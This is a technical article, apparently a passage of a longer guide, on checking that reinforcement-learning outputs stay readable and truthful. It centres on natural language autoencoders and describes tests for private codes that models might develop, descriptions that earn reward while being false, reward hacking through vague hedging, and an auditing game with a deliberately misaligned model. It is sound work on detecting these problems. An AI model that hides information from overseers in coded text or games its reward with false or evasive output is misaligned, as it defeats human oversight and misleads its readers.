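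The scorer gave the three models 92.2%, 85.7% and 65.3%, ranking them in the same order as the human readers did. However, it was built from the same Norwegian base model as the top two, so it could miss some of the errors they make. Its scores can also change for reasons other than fluency. Early in one reinforcement-learning run, the score was only 87.5%, mainly because the model sometimes replied in English. It then rose to about 93% and stayed there for the rest of the run.

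The model that supplied the reward didn't have to write fluently itself. The researchers trained generators with eight judges, whose own fluency scores ranged from 39.0% to 84.2%. The generators all scored between 92.1% and 94.2%, with almost no correlation between a judge's fluency and its generator's. The reward covered qualities such as correctness and safety but did not target fluency. The judges were used to supply a reward, so these results don't show that a disfluent model can detect disfluent text. A developer who uses a model judge for blind reading should first test it against human readers, as Samuel and colleagues tested their scorer.

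### Paraphrasing the output

A paraphrase changes the words and keeps the meaning, so a reward that depends on meaning should mostly survive it. If the output is a reasoning trace, the program gives the paraphrased reasoning back to the generator and lets it write the answer. If the output is a summary or description, the program can score the paraphrase directly. The share of the reward that survives is

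$$\frac{R_{\text{paraphrase}} - R_{\text{none}}}{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{none}}},$$

where $R_{\text{none}}$ is the reward without the text. Suppose a trained generator's accuracy is 0.80 with its own reasoning, 0.50 with a paraphrase and 0.30 with no reasoning. Only 40% of the benefit survives. If the starting checkpoint's figures are 0.60, 0.57 and 0.30, 90% survives. (All of these numbers are illustrative.) The comparison with the starting checkpoint matters because paraphrasing always loses some detail.

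The test doesn't work when the reward is for the wording itself, as in writing poetry or simplifying news articles. It can also miss shorthand, because a capable model may paraphrase "Merge is owner-gated" as "Only owners can merge" without lowering the reward, even though many readers would have struggled with the original. Blind reading is the better check for shorthand.

### Natural language autoencoders

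Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are a good test of these methods because their reward doesn't require readable text. They turn an activation, a list of numbers that represents a language model's internal state at one token, into an English description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) uses two models. An activation verbaliser writes the description, and an activation reconstructor estimates the original numbers from it.

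The verbaliser is the generator, and its reward is higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt one and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

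Both models learn during training, so they could develop a private code, much as the two translators' English drifted in Lee and colleagues' game. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the variance explained kept rising. The researchers responded with a supervised warm start, fine-tuning both models on written examples before reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these examples by summarising what a language model might use to predict the next words of many text snippets. The verbaliser learned to write the summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to rebuild the activations from the summaries.

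After the warm start, the variance explained was typically 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the Claude models in the study, and the descriptions stayed readable. A KL penalty also helped, and its reference was the verbaliser just after the warm start, according to Šekrst and Geld (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

Anthropic also released versions for open models. kitft's model card *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* reports 75.2% of variance explained for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but gives no KL weight. Independent versions do give one. ceselder's *Gemma-4-26B-A4B NLA* used a weight of 0.01 with the frozen warm-started verbaliser as the reference, and variance explained rose from 33% to between 51% and 55%.

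*Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, a larger Qwen version by ceselder, uses the same KL weight and a length penalty of 0.01 for every token beyond 192. The length penalty has the same form as the counted penalty, but it counts tokens over the limit instead of unlikely tokens. The task reward rose by only about 0.11 over the first 590 steps, so going eleven tokens over the limit would cancel that gain.

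Chalnev independently developed a similar method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, but its KL reference is the original language model, which receives only the generated text and not the activation. This reference therefore measures whether the description resembles ordinary text, whereas a warm-started reference measures whether it still resembles the warm-start examples.

That distinction matters if the examples have faults. In the Norwegian study, reinforcement learning after a warm start on 1,000 English examples ended with a fluency score of 94.2%, compared with 91.0% when the warm start used a machine translation of the same examples. The style of Claude's summaries, short paragraphs with bold headings, likewise persisted throughout the autoencoders' training.

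### Tests for a hidden code

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewriting the descriptions and measuring how well the reconstructor could still rebuild the activations. Paraphrasing, shuffling the bullet points and translating into French each caused only a small drop in variance explained, and the drop did not grow during training. If the verbaliser had hidden much information in its exact wording or the order of its points, these changes should have destroyed it.

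Two other rewrites did much more damage. One made the description coherent by removing contradictory claims, and the other reduced it to a paragraph of two or three sentences. The damage may have grown late in training. The researchers point out that these rewrites remove information, so some damage is expected and isn't clear evidence of a code. That is reasonable, but the contradictory claims may have carried information that a human reader would not get from them. A code made of claims, such as mentioning a king whenever some unrelated number is high, would survive paraphrase and translation.

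Another test is to use an independent reconstructor, because a private code should be of little use to a model that did not help develop it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores explanations with both a co-trained reconstructor and an independent one, much like using a second reference model for a naturalness penalty. A much higher score from the co-trained reconstructor would suggest a private code, although the independent one may just be worse at the task.

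Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes, but they think one would probably emerge under enough optimisation pressure. The warm start and KL penalty prevented a collapse into gibberish, but writing quality still declined steadily during training, which gives some reason for caution. In informal experiments, removing a logarithm from the reward gave substantially better writing at the same variance explained, though training was slower.

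A developer who runs these tests should also try them on text that is known to contain a code, such as garbled outputs from a failed run. If paraphrasing this text doesn't lower its reward, the test is too weak to show much about fluent outputs.

### What happens to wording that earns nothing

Independent researchers later tested how much the warm-start examples affect the final descriptions. They used Anthropic's released code on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and added the same sentence, calling for the destruction of Carthage, to every example. After the warm start, the verbaliser reliably ended its descriptions with this sentence. The sentence disappeared completely within the first 100 of about 780 reinforcement learning steps.

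The researchers attribute this to the 150-token limit on descriptions. A fixed sentence gives the reconstructor no information about a particular activation, so the verbaliser got more reward by using the space for something else. A KL penalty towards the warm-started model would have favoured keeping the sentence, but it was evidently too weak.

They then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the examples themselves, mostly as metaphors. This took longer to remove. Carthage still appeared in 9% of the descriptions after 100 steps and in 0.6% after 200.

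An outcome-only reward normally neither favours nor penalises wording that doesn't affect the result, but under a length limit every unnecessary word takes the place of a useful one. In another experiment that supports this explanation, subtracting a small penalty for each token made an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's descriptions 28% shorter with almost no change in variance explained. A penalty twice as large made them about 40% shorter and lowered variance explained by only 0.015. Much of the original wording was evidently unnecessary for reconstruction but had remained while there was room for it.

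The same thing could happen to ordinary outputs. If a task has a tight length limit and the reward depends on a final answer, training may remove explanations, qualifications and connecting words that help only a human reader. Penalising unlikely tokens would not prevent this, because the penalty applies only to words that are present. The developer would have to directly reward text that includes what readers need, or allow more space for it.

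In the Norwegian study, reinforcement learning removed the sentence about Carthage but not the translated phrasing, probably because slightly unnatural phrasing takes up little or no extra space and did not lower the reward. Reinforcement learning may therefore leave in place only the warm-start faults that don't lower the reward.

### Readable text that isn't true

A description can be natural, contain no hidden code and still be false. Šekrst and Geld argue that good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that it is correct. An incorrect label can still identify something if it always goes with the same thing.

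Chalnev's *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, for example, reports that the reconstruction from a description was closest to the right activation, out of a pool of 1,000, 95.7% of the time. Yet the descriptions often got details wrong. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, the description had Sarah with marbles.

In a more severe test than adding the Carthage sentence, the same researchers asked Claude to make every statement in the warm-start examples false, then trained as usual. The resulting autoencoder explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for one that started from normal examples. A model judge rated 0.7% of its claims as plausible descriptions of the text, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. Reinforcement learning had lowered the normal one's share from 21% after the warm start.

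One reason may be that even the false examples usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word is very useful for reconstruction. The false claims may also have followed a pattern that the reconstructor could learn. These results come from one small model and a small dataset. For the Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the text, but it stayed roughly flat during training.

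The most direct check is to compare claims with the source text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, points out that this makes invented details about the text easy to catch, but false claims about the model's internal reasoning are harder to catch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes more than details, and trust claims more when they recur across neighbouring tokens, because both are more often true.

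They also deleted claims one at a time and measured the effect on reconstruction. Deleting true claims did more harm on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to verify single claims. Deletion is also useful alongside paraphrasing for other kinds of output. If removing a paragraph never affects the reward, the paragraph may be harmless filler, but the reward is no evidence that it is accurate.

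Another test is to change the description's meaning on purpose and see whether the model's output changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit and related words to fit a mouse, then reconstructed an activation from each version of the description. When they added the difference between the two to the model's internal state, the couplet ended on the new rhyme about half the time. This suggests that the content of the description had some connection with what the model did next. However, Šekrst and Geld note that such tests don't establish what the original state was, such as whether it was a belief or only a tendency towards some output.

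A practical test is whether the text helps someone do a task. In Anthropic's auditing game, an automated investigator had to discover the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model without access to the data that had produced the motivation. The investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, so the descriptions must have contained some usable information despite their errors.

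Usefulness can fall while the reward rises. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed 12 training runs on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Results on all of their tests improved during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying when a book was written and less likely to mention a plausible method behind the model's answer to a maths problem. Results on other tests continued to improve for most of the run. A developer who relied on the reward alone would have had no reason to stop early, and one who used a single outside test might have stopped at the wrong time.

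Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by adding the check to the reward, using a model judge to reward verifiably true claims and penalise verifiably false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which is an easy way to avoid false claims. Using the judge only for a final 50 steps made the claims substantially more accurate, and among the other tests only sensitivity to artificially injected concepts clearly fell. Once a check has been part of the reward, even briefly, the developer needs a different check to find out how the generator has adapted to it.
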